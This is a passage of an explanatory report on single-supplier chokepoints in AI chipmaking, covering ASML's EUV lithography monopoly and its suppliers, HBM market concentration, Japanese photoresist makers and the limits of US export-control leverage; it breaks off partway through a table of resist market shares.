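# Single-supplier chokepoints in AI chipmaking and the limits of US leverage

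## How an AI chip is made and when a supplier becomes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by one or a few suppliers that buyers cannot replace quickly enough to matter. The most advanced AI chips depend on several. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the only machines that print chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. A handful of Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The United States uses this concentration to hold back China's AI industry. But most of the suppliers answer to the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments, and China dominates the supply of several materials the industry needs, including gallium. US leverage depends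 first on where each input enters production.

### From design to server

An AI accelerator is a chip package for training and running AI models. It combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of memory. Nvidia's B200 is a useful example because the research organisation Epoch AI has estimated what each part costs. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the main figures, some with wide error bars.

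Nvidia designs the chip but owns no fab, or chip factory, so it sends the finished layout to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC builds up the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the coating. A chemical developer washes part of the coating away, and the fab etches or deposits material through the gaps. It then strips off the remaining resist and repeats the process dozens of times. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers of a chip like the B200, and older deep-ultraviolet machines print the coarser ones.

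EUV machines and photoresist are both used in the lithography step, and neither becomes part of the finished chip, but a cutoff in their supply would have different effects. A fab runs a lithography machine for years, so if it can no longer buy new ones, it can keep producing as long as it can maintain the ones it has, but it cannot easily expand. Photoresist is used up in production, so a fab that runs out of it has to stop.

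The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Epoch AI estimates that a processed wafer costs $17,000 and guesses that the yield, the share of dies that work, is 60 percent. A wafer has room for about 64 dies of this size by the usual geometric estimate, so about 38 would work, at a cost of roughly $445 each, or about $900 for the pair.

The memory comes from different fabs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make dies of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and stack them to form HBM. They also use photoresist, and EUV machines for some layers of their newer dies, so both the logic and the memory in an accelerator depend on these inputs. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM. At Epoch's central price of $15 a gigabyte, that memory costs about $2,900, more than three times the cost of the logic.

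TSMC then joins the parts in a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the main form of advanced packaging. In the version for the B200, tiny silicon bridges connect the logic dies and the memory stacks. This step costs about $1,100, and mistakes cost the most here because nobody can recover the dies or the memory from a package that fails its test. Epoch estimates the yield at 65 to 95 percent and the loss at about $1,000 for each good unit. (A yield of 79 percent would give that loss.) Power delivery, the circuit board and final assembly make up the remaining $500 or so. Nvidia sells most of these modules on boards or trays to server makers, who build them into servers for data centres.

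According to Epoch AI, the logic dies go through the fab roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before, by which time the memory must be on hand. In the same analysis, Epoch finds that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its most advanced logic wafers. Epoch concludes that packaging and memory were the main constraints on AI chip production that year.

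EUV lithography matters no less than packaging, even though EUV machines were not the binding limit on accelerators in 2025. Other products used most of the advanced wafers that year, and AI companies could in principle outbid the makers of those products. But practically every advanced wafer still needed ASML's machines. A bottleneck is whatever runs short in a given year, and it eases when a supplier builds another line. A chokepoint can go unnoticed for years while supply is ample, then become a problem as soon as someone cuts off access.

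### Three tests

A passage in Goldman Sachs' *Global Institute Dialogues* describes a chokepoint as an area where one country is dominant and few if any substitutes exist. That leaves out time, which is most of what the argument over China is about. A supplier is a chokepoint, as the term is used here, if it passes three tests:

- there are few suppliers;
- buyers have no ready substitute for what they sell;
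- building a replacement takes a long time.

Many concentrated markets fail at least one. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt, but battery makers have reduced their need for it. Cobalt-free cells went from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Those figures come from a State University of New York economist's paper measuring concentration across the AI supply chain (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Gallium is a harder case, because China makes about 99 percent of the raw metal and chipmakers have no material substitute. But gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, and Western refineries that already process about a third of the world's alumina recover almost none of it. They would need to add a recovery circuit, a much smaller job than opening a mine (often a decade or more from discovery to first output), let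 alone learning to build an EUV machine.

Whether an interruption is long enough to make a supplier a chokepoint also depends on who is affected. A two-year interruption could ruin a company racing to train the next model but be tolerable for a government with a fifteen-year industrial plan.

Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, sets a stricter standard for the number of suppliers. He argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint and has more limited leverage with a smaller share. His examples include Nvidia, with more than 85 percent of the AI chip market, and China, with about 90 percent of rare-earth refining. HBM would fail this standard if one counted firms but might not if one counted countries, and the usual measure of concentration helps explain why.

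### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single seller scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum. Squaring market shares gives large suppliers far more weight than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

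For HBM, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 57 percent of sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung 22 and Micron 21. So

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

and 10,000 / 4,174 is about 2.4 equal firms. Akimitsu uses this figure for HBM and sets it beside the other steps, all as of July 2026. The last column below is simply 10,000 divided by the index.

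| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production (counted by country) | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

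Akimitsu's main finding, shown in this table, is that concentration is moderate among cloud companies and AI developers but several times higher for the physical inputs further up the chain. Regulators focus mostly on the cloud companies and developers. He adds that antitrust law can do little about the physical inputs, since merger review cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or control another country's refineries.

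The ordering looks solid, but the individual numbers are less certain. The gallium row is calculated by country and the others by firm, so China's score could be near the maximum even if several Chinese producers compete with one another. Akimitsu omits suppliers that his sources group together when he squares the shares, so his values are lower bounds. Several of the chip figures are estimates by market trackers, and he has no figure for photoresists.

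A bigger problem is that the index captures only the first of the three tests, so it can improve when a buyer's options have not, as happened with HBM. For the second quarter of 2025, Counterpoint put SK Hynix's share at 64 percent, Samsung's at 15 and Micron's at 21, which gives an index of 4,762. A year later the shares were 50, 33 and 18 percent, and the index had fallen to 3,913, or about 2.6 equal firms. That is a clear improvement by antitrust standards, but it came from Samsung taking sales from SK Hynix. No new supplier had appeared, and a Chinese buyer that all three companies refuse to serve was no better off.

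For a question about states, it makes more sense to add up the market shares of the firms in each country. In late 2025 South Korea held 79 percent of the HBM market and the United States 21 percent, which gives a concentration index of 79² + 21² = 6,682, much closer to monopoly than the index calculated by firm. South Korea comes near Fishman's standard, but the United States, with one supplier and a fifth of the market, does not. To close this chokepoint at all, the United States needs South Korea's cooperation or some legal hold over South Korean companies.

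### Expensive inputs and missing inputs

Akimitsu argues that for most small inputs controlled by a monopolist, the danger is losing the supply, and that the high prices a monopolist might charge hardly matter.

His argument rests on the share of a product's cost that goes to the input. Call the input's price p, the quantity used in each unit x, and the unit cost of the product C. The cost share is then θ = px/C. If the recipe stays fixed, a rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by the same percentage multiplied by θ:

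change in C (%) = θ × change in p (%)

Suppose a material accounts for $6.40 of a B200's $6,400 cost, so θ is 0.1 percent. (The figure is illustrative; Akimitsu calls gallium's share of a chip's cost negligible but gives no number.) If the material's price rises tenfold, a 900 percent increase, it adds $57.60 to the accelerator's cost, or 0.9 percent. Nobody would cancel an order over that. But if the material is unavailable at any price, no accelerators can be made.

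This seems right for gallium and probably for photoresist. Even the B200's logic, including all its lithography, costs only $900, or 14 percent of the total. Doubling TSMC's wafer prices would therefore add 14 percent to the accelerator's cost, before counting dies lost in packaging.

Akimitsu extends the argument to the whole supply chain, but HBM is an exception because its suppliers can hurt customers by raising prices as well as by refusing to sell. HBM accounts for $2,900 of the B200's $6,400 cost, or about 45 percent, so doubling its price would raise the module's cost by 45 percent, and by more if memory lost in failed packages is included. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across all the AI chips of the four large designers rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025.

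An input's share of the final product's cost also affects the seller. If a government bans exports of a material that accounts for a thousandth of that cost, its companies lose little revenue, but the buyer may lose a whole production line. A ban on something expensive, such as a lithography machine or a year's supply of HBM, costs the seller substantial revenue, and the seller will complain to its government.

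### How states use a supplier's position

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) is the standard account of how a commercial position like ASML's becomes an instrument of state power. They argue that global business tends to run through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, not geopolitical ends, and economies of scale and accumulated know-how then make them hard to replace. A state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

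To exploit a hub, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies there. Where several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, with its headquarters near Brussels, and by 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States can have a country's banks shut out of it, but only with allied consent. Their contrasting case is the internet, where the United States can collect information from the companies that run the hubs, even without its allies, but has no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut out.

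Chipmaking resembles SWIFT more than the internet. Its hubs are in several friendly jurisdictions, and the United States has an elaborate system of export controls but no direct authority over a factory in the Netherlands or South Korea. Farrell and Newman's theory does not fully fit chipmaking, since they developed it by studying flows of messages and data and mention supply chains only in passing. SWIFT grew stronger as more banks joined, whereas ASML's strength comes mostly from knowing how to build something that others cannot.

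Scholars disagree about how long such positions last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held an older liberal view, expected imbalances in global networks to shrink as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman argue against that view, but they claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term. The history they recount also includes a warning that rivals may look for ways around a hub. When Britain dominated the world's submarine cables before the First World War, Germany began developing wireless. In their later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman concede more to the other side, writing that the United States now faces rivals with chokepoints of their own.

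### What "US leverage" can mean

People who argue about US leverage over chipmaking often have different purposes in mind, and a chokepoint that works well for one purpose can be useless for another.

Some mean **denying China**, which is keeping Chinese companies from getting accelerators, memory, machines and materials. This works as long as China has no replacements and cannot get around the controls.

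Others mean **directing allies**, or getting the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments to restrict their own companies on terms Washington prefers. A Policy Magazine review of Fishman's book counts semiconductors among the fields in which American allies hold chokepoints that complement those of the United States. This assumes that the allies agree with Washington. When they don't, the United States has to pressure them before it can pressure China.

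The most ambitious meaning is **slowing AI development everywhere**, including at American companies, by limiting the supply of AI hardware. Denying China that hardware does not advance this goal and may even work against it. In late 2025, LaPedus reported in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* that HBM makers had already sold out their output and appeared to have sold out 2026 as well. When supply is that short, memory that a supplier is barred from shipping to China goes to another customer, quite likely an American one.

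The legal tools fit the first two purposes. An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or know-how to a particular foreign buyer or destination. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign companies and organisations that suppliers may not provide with specified goods without such a licence. The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends American control to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or parts, and is the main legal basis on which the US government claims authority over what a Dutch or South Korean factory sells. All three tools govern sales to foreigners, so an American company can buy any number of accelerators for a data centre in Texas without an export licence.

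## EUV lithography and the firms behind its only seller

An export licence matters most when the buyer has no other supplier, and the EUV lithography machine is the clearest case in chipmaking. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025, according to its *Strategic report* for that year, and no other company sold any. ASML is the only seller partly because of the physics of EUV light and partly because of a small group of German and American suppliers, some of which also have no competitors.

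### How the machine works

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask, the master copy for one layer of the chip. An EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and much of the difficulty of EUV lithography is producing enough of that light.

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets a second, each about a third as wide as a human hair, through a vacuum chamber. An infrared laser hits each droplet twice, first with a weak pulse that flattens it into a disc, then with a pulse that turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which a curved mirror called the collector gathers and sends into the rest of the machine.

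Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the whole path has to be a vacuum and the machine cannot use lenses. It uses mirrors with a coating of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers, each a few nanometres thick. Every layer reflects a little, and the reflections add up, but even a very good mirror returns only about 70 percent of what reaches it. After ten mirrors,

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

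so less than 3 percent of the light remains. The losses explain why ASML works so hard on the power of the source. In April 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt version, which it described as the product of 25 years of engineering.

The mask is a mirror too, with absorbing material wherever the pattern should be dark. Further mirrors shrink its image to a quarter of the size and throw it onto the wafer. They light only a narrow strip at a time, so the mask and the wafer have to move in step while the strip sweeps across one chip, and then the stage carrying the wafer jumps to the next. It has to place each layer over the one below to within a nanometre or two, and do so quickly. ASML rates its standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. (A fab that needs more light for each exposure gets fewer.)

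### How small it can print

ASML uses a formula called the Rayleigh criterion to describe the finest detail a machine can print:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist, the mask and the angle of the lighting. It cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines in one exposure, and 0.3 is a demanding but realistic value for production. With k₁ at 0.3:

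| Machine | Calculation | Smallest half-pitch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV | 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-aperture (high-NA) EUV | 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 | 7 nm |

The wavelength falls by a factor of 14 between the first two rows, but the half-pitch falls only by 3.5, because mirrors in a vacuum take in a much narrower cone than lenses working through water. High-NA machines win some of that back. (Names such as "3-nanometre" are labels for a generation of chips. The tightest wiring in recent generations has a half-pitch of roughly 12 to 14 nanometres, close to what one ordinary EUV exposure can do.)

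The wider cone keeps the image sharp over a shorter depth. That depth shrinks with the square of the numerical aperture, so raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 leaves about a third of it, and the wafer has to be flatter and the resist thinner. High-NA optics also print only half the usual area in one exposure, about 429 square millimetres. A B200 logic die, at around 800 square millimetres, would need either two exposures joined along a seam or a different design.

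Chipmakers are adopting the high-NA machines slowly. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that Intel is targeting 2028, Samsung 2028 for memory and later for logic, and TSMC 2030 or 2031. The chokepoint for the rest of this decade is therefore mainly the ordinary EUV machine.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

A fab without EUV can still get below 43 nanometres by multiple patterning, which builds up one layer in several rounds. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. In another version, the fab prints lines in a single exposure, deposits a thin film on both sides of each one, then removes the printed lines and keeps the sidewalls as the pattern. This doubles the number of lines, and doing it twice quadruples it.

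If each line printed by an immersion machine is turned into two, the half-pitch works out to about 21 nanometres. Turning each line into four brings it to about 11, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print. Immersion machines can therefore reach the dimensions of quite advanced chips. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre generation this way in 2018, without EUV, and Chinese fabs rely on the same method.

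The sidewall method makes only regular parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures, each with its own mask, to cut them into a circuit. Every round adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, and ties up machines that could have been working on other wafers. If the second set of lines is slightly misaligned, the gap on one side of each line becomes too narrow and the gap on the other too wide.

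Small losses from each exposure also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each critical exposure and the etching after it ruin 1 percent of the dies, and that a chip has 20 such layers. With one exposure per layer, 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, of the dies survive. With three per layer, the chip goes through 60 exposures, and 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 percent, survive. On a wafer with room for 64 large dies, the difference is about 17 working chips.

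ASML argues that a single EUV exposure needs fewer masks and steps than multiple patterning and gives higher yield. ASML has an interest in saying so, because it earns far more from an EUV machine than from an immersion one, but its customers' behaviour supports the claim. DRAM makers, who watch costs closely, used more EUV in 2025 as the cost per exposure fell. Multiple patterning is still a real substitute for a buyer who can bear lower output and higher cost, which a government may be willing to do even where a company selling chips in an open market could not.

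### How ASML came to be alone

The United States did much to create the Dutch monopoly in EUV lithography that it now wants to direct. Researchers in Japan and the United States, not ASML, invented the method and printed the first patterns with it in the 1980s. In 1997 Intel formed a consortium that paid three American national laboratories, Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley, to develop it. The laboratories belonged to the Department of Energy, so the US government had a say in who could use the results. Political objections in Washington kept out Nikon and Canon, the leading Japanese makers of lithography machines. ASML joined in 1999, and two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, a struggling American competitor.

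Nikon and Canon continued EUV research in Japan, and Nikon built a prototype. But ASML was taking the immersion market from them, which left them less income to spend on a project with an uncertain outcome. By the early 2010s both had given up on EUV. They still compete with ASML in older deep-ultraviolet machines, though of the two only Nikon makes an immersion model.

ASML shipped two experimental EUV machines in 2006, then spent more than a decade making the technology useful. The main problem was the light source, which for years produced a fraction of the power a factory needed. In 2012 ASML's three biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, together bought 23 percent of the company for nearly €4 billion and promised about €1.4 billion more for research. The following year ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company developing the light source. ASML shipped its first EUV system for high-volume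 manufacturing in 2018.

A newcomer would have to repeat much of this while ASML moves ahead. ASML spent about €23 billion on research across all its products from 2019 to 2025. A second seller would be competing for a share of a market with perhaps half a dozen customers, who together buy a few dozen machines a year. Those customers would like a second source, but they have already paid for one EUV programme, and a rival's first machines would almost certainly be worse than ASML's. These obstacles would deter competitors even without laws or patents to keep them out.

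### The suppliers beneath ASML

ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys about 80 percent of the parts, by value, from other companies. It has some 5,100 suppliers. Many specialised EUV parts each come from a single company, because ASML finds that paying two companies to develop the same part often makes no economic sense.

| Part of the machine | Maker | Country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirrors and other optics | Carl Zeiss SMT, Oberkochen | Germany |
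| Laser that hits the tin | Trumpf, Ditzingen | Germany |
| Tin-droplet light source | ASML's former Cymer business, San Diego | United States |
| Modules that hold and move the mask | ASML, Wilton, Connecticut | United States |
| Wafer clamps and tables | ASML, Berlin | Germany |
| Final assembly and testing | ASML, Veldhoven | Netherlands |

Zeiss is ASML's most important supplier. The two have an exclusive arrangement, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can build. ASML warns investors that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss stopped delivering for long. ASML owns just under a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, so the two companies are unlikely to end the arrangement. A competitor to ASML would presumably need another mirror supplier, but no other company sells mirrors of this quality in quantity.

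Trumpf is in a similar position with its carbon-dioxide laser, which has to hit tens of thousands of moving droplets a second with tens of kilowatts of power. Two of the parts that would be hardest to replace are therefore made in Germany, although public debate about EUV exports focuses on The Hague and Washington.

The American share is smaller, but it matters more legally than its size suggests because it can bring the machines under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. China is also part of the supply chain, since the machines contain magnets that need rare earths. ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions on them in early 2024.

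### Output, price and customers

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, 44 ordinary and four high-NA, up from 42 and two a year earlier. It doesn't publish a price list, but the chip-industry newsletter chippub puts its 2025 EUV system sales at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million a machine. Tom's Hardware reports sales of 17 machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which gives the same average. High-NA machines cost around €350 million each when ASML first sold them, so an ordinary one probably costs a little less than the average.

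A machine at that price does an enormous amount of work. Suppose it runs at half its rated speed over a whole year, to allow for maintenance and slower exposures, and that a logic wafer needs 20 EUV exposures:

230 × 24 × 365 × 0.5 ≈ 1 million exposures a year

1 million / 20 ≈ 50,000 wafers a year

According to Epoch AI's figures, a wafer yields about 38 working B200 dies, enough for 19 accelerators at two dies each. One machine can therefore process enough wafers in a year to supply the logic for roughly 950,000 accelerators. If the fab writes off €240 million over five years, the machine costs about €48 per exposure, €950 per wafer and €50 per B200. The cost per B200 is less than 1 percent of the $6,400 the module costs to make.

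This estimate rests on rough assumptions and leaves out servicing, electricity and the EUV exposures needed to make the memory. But two conclusions would hold even if the true figure were three times higher. ASML could double its price without raising the price of an AI chip much. And because a few machines can make so many chips, controls meant to deny a country EUV have to block nearly every machine.

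Customers have ordered far ahead. ASML's backlog was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, including €25.5 billion for EUV, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. The EUV orders equal more than two years of EUV sales at the 2025 rate. The orders are fairly firm, since ASML counts only those for which it has accepted a written authorisation (ASML, 2026).

ASML doesn't name its largest customers in its accounts, but one accounted for 23.9 percent of its 2025 sales and the top two together for 38 percent. heise online's *Lithography systems* mentions the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SK Hynix in its report on ASML's record year, and Micron also uses EUV. Washington is trying to direct a company whose biggest customers are mostly in Asia. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan took 32 percent of equipment sales, South Korea 31 percent and the United States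 13 percent.

### What limits expansion, and why buyers stay

ASML is raising output quickly. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) reported that it could make about 65 ordinary EUV machines that year. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 machines and then 110, compared with 44 sold in 2025.

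The machines are also getting faster. A model due in early 2027 should process 260 wafers an hour, and in a first-quarter transcript ASML (2026) gave 330 as its target for 2031. If these plans hold, the machines ASML builds in 2028 could expose nearly three times as many wafers an hour as those it sold in 2025 (110 machines at 260 wafers an hour, against 44 at 230). ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and these add capacity sooner than new machines can.

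Even so, by the time ASML reported its third-quarter results, its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, no longer expected the output planned for 2027 and 2028 to meet demand. Customers were placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2029 and 2030. EUV machines, already a chokepoint because only ASML sells them, may therefore also come to limit accelerator production, which they did not do in 2025.

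Supplier capacity and a shortage of skilled engineers seem to limit ASML's output more than floor space does. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the company hopes to meet demand within its existing cleanrooms. But Zeiss and other suppliers have to expand too, and some need permits for new buildings. ASML also has to train most of its engineers itself because other industries do not produce people with the right skills.

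ASML also has a reason to be careful about adding capacity. Chipmakers have cut orders sharply in past downturns, and a company that builds for peak demand can end up with idle factories. Building too little is less risky for a monopolist, because disappointed customers have to wait. This gives ASML an incentive to underbuild, though I would not read much bad faith into this, given how fast the company is growing.

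A chipmaker that doesn't want to wait for an EUV machine can't buy one elsewhere. The only fallback is multiple patterning on immersion machines, and ASML is the main seller of those as well. Chipmakers also develop their masks, resists and process settings around a particular machine over several years, so even an equally good rival machine would take a long time to bring into production. Once the machine is running, the fab depends on ASML for spare parts, software and on-site engineers. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

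By the third quarter of 2026, ASML had finished negotiating higher prices with its main customers, to take effect partly in 2027 and fully from 2028. Its gross margin had already reached 57.5 percent, up from 51.6 percent a year before. These customers have some leverage, because losing even one of the largest would hurt ASML badly, but they can use it only by buying fewer machines than they need.

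### Attempts to build an alternative

China has its own programme to build EUV machines. xLight, a Palo Alto company founded in 2021, has the most government funding of any attempt outside China. Its executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel.

xLight wants to replace the tin droplets with a free-electron laser. Such a laser accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side, and the swerving electrons give off light. The operator can set its wavelength by changing the energy of the electrons or the strength of the magnets. The equipment is far too large to fit in a lithography machine, so xLight plans to install it outside the fab and pipe the light to several machines at once, as Converge Digest describes.

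In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a non-binding letter of intent to give xLight up to $150 million in return for equity of equal value. *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (Bowden, 2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the stake could make the government xLight's largest shareholder. The department signed the final award on 2 June 2026. The money will fund building and demonstrating a prototype at a research complex in Albany, New York, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The department hopes for more power, better efficiency and higher yield.

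Even if xLight succeeded, chipmakers would still depend on ASML as the only seller of EUV machines. xLight's laser would replace the San Diego source and the Trumpf laser, but the fab would still need Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's stages, and ASML would have to adapt its machines to take light from outside. The Dutch machines would then run on light from a company partly owned by the US government, which could give Washington more influence over ASML.

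xLight also has to beat a moving target. ASML's 1,000-watt demonstration suggests that tin droplets have a good way to go, and they have the advantage that when one source fails, only one machine stops. If a laser feeding a whole row of machines fails, the row stops, so a fab would probably want a spare.

Other projects would do without ASML entirely. In 2023 Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned mould into the resist and needs neither EUV light nor mirrors. Nanoimprint is cheap and can make very fine lines, but the mould touches the wafer, so dirt and wear cause defects, and aligning one layer with the next is difficult. No chipmaker is known to use it for the critical layers of advanced logic in volume. Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it was developing lithography with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It had printed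 fine patterns in the laboratory, far short of the dozens of aligned layers on thousands of wafers a day that volume production requires. ASML took twelve years to get from its experimental machines of 2006 to its first production system, and its customers paid part of the cost.

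## Photoresists and the Japanese firms that make them

An EUV machine can't pattern chips without photoresist, a coating that accounts for a tiny part of a chip's cost. Several companies make it, but nearly all are Japanese, so Japan's government could cut off most of the world's supply.

### How a resist takes the pattern

Most resists for advanced chips are polymers dissolved in a solvent, together with a photoacid generator, a compound that releases acid on exposure to light. A coating machine drops the liquid onto the wafer, spins it into a film a few tens of nanometres thick and bakes off the solvent. The lithography machine then projects the pattern, and acid forms where the light lands. During a second bake the acid breaks bonds in the polymer, which makes the exposed parts soluble, and a liquid developer washes them away. (Some resists work in reverse. Light hardens the film, and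 the developer removes the unexposed parts.)

The acid acts as a catalyst, so one molecule can break many bonds during the bake. Chemists call such a film a chemically amplified resist. The amplification makes up for a shortage of light, which is worse in EUV machines than in any earlier kind.

EUV light also comes in larger packets. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, which gives 6.4 for immersion DUV and 92 for EUV. For the same total energy, an EUV exposure therefore has about 14 times fewer photons. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a moderate one for EUV, about 20 photons reach each square nanometre. A patch 2 nanometres across gets about 80, and if the film absorbs a fifth of them, 16 do any work. Photons arrive at random, and their number typically varies by its square root:

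√16 / 16 = 25%

One patch along the edge of a line gets too much light and the next too little, so the edge comes out ragged. Four times the light raises the photon count to 64 and cuts the variation to 12.5 percent. But each exposure then takes about four times as long, so a machine that cost some €240 million processes far fewer wafers. The resist maker can instead let the acid spread further during the bake. This evens out the randomness with less light, but it blurs the finest lines. Engineers call this the trade-off between resolution, edge roughness and sensitivity, and no recipe does well on all three.

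*Trends in High-End Photoresists*, by the Mizuho Bank analyst Murashige (2023), describes an additional blur that EUV causes. The photon knocks an electron out of the polymer, and the electron has to lose most of its energy in collisions before it can set off the acid generator. The acid therefore appears a little way from where the photon landed. The generator is also unevenly spread through the film.

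### Metal-oxide and dry resists

One remedy is to attach the acid generator to the polymer chain, which spreads it more evenly. Chipmakers like this approach because they can keep a process they know, but in 2023 it was unclear whether it would work beyond the 2-nanometre generation.

Metal-oxide resists don't use the acid. They contain small clusters built around a metal, usually tin. Under EUV light, the clusters bond to one another and harden. Inpria, the American company that pioneered these resists, claims that they absorb EUV light about five times as efficiently as organic resists, have building blocks a fifth of the size, and withstand etching 10 to 100 times better. These figures come from the seller, but Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use the material on some layers of their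 next DRAM generation. Its main drawbacks are that leftover metal can ruin a chip and that liquid developer can topple very fine lines.

Lam Research, an American equipment maker, worked with ASML and the Belgian research institute imec on a dry resist, which a machine deposits from vapour instead of applying as a liquid, and later removes by dry etching. This uses less material and electricity but requires new equipment, and Murashige expected fabs to take a long time to reach high yields with it.

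Dry resist could also weaken Japan's position in coater-developers, the machines beside lithography tools that spin on ordinary resist, bake it and develop it. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of these machines and nearly all of those used with EUV tools. Losing access to new coater-developers would hurt a fab only slowly, as with lithography machines. Lam's dry-resist process would move some of the coater-developer and resist business to the United States.

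### Who makes them, and how much

Kodak developed photoresists in the United States in the 1950s. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began work on them in 1962, and JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu Chemical followed. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo now has the largest market share. *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, ranks it and JSR as the two leaders in EUV resists. Suppliers outside Japan include the American company Qnity Electronics, which DuPont spun off in November 2025, and Dongjin Semichem in South Korea.

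Published market shares vary, partly because they cover different products and groups of companies. For EUV resists, Tom's Hardware and the Korean outlet Digital Today give the combined share of the same three companies, while TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) gives a share for Japan as a whole. For all photoresists, Taiwan's Liberty Times cites the combined share of four companies, and TrendForce's *Japan Ramps Up Photoresist Investment for 2nm Chips* (2025) cites that of Japanese producers together.

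| What was counted | Share | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV resist output: Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu | nearly 85% | industry estimates, in Tom's Hardware |
| EUV resist market: the same companies | about 90% | QYResearch, in Digital Today |
| EUV resists: all Japanese makers | 95% | Commercial Times, in TrendForce |
| All resists, 2021: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | 72.5% | ResearchInChina, in Liberty Times |
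| All resists: all Japanese makers | about 91% | Nikkei, in TrendForce |

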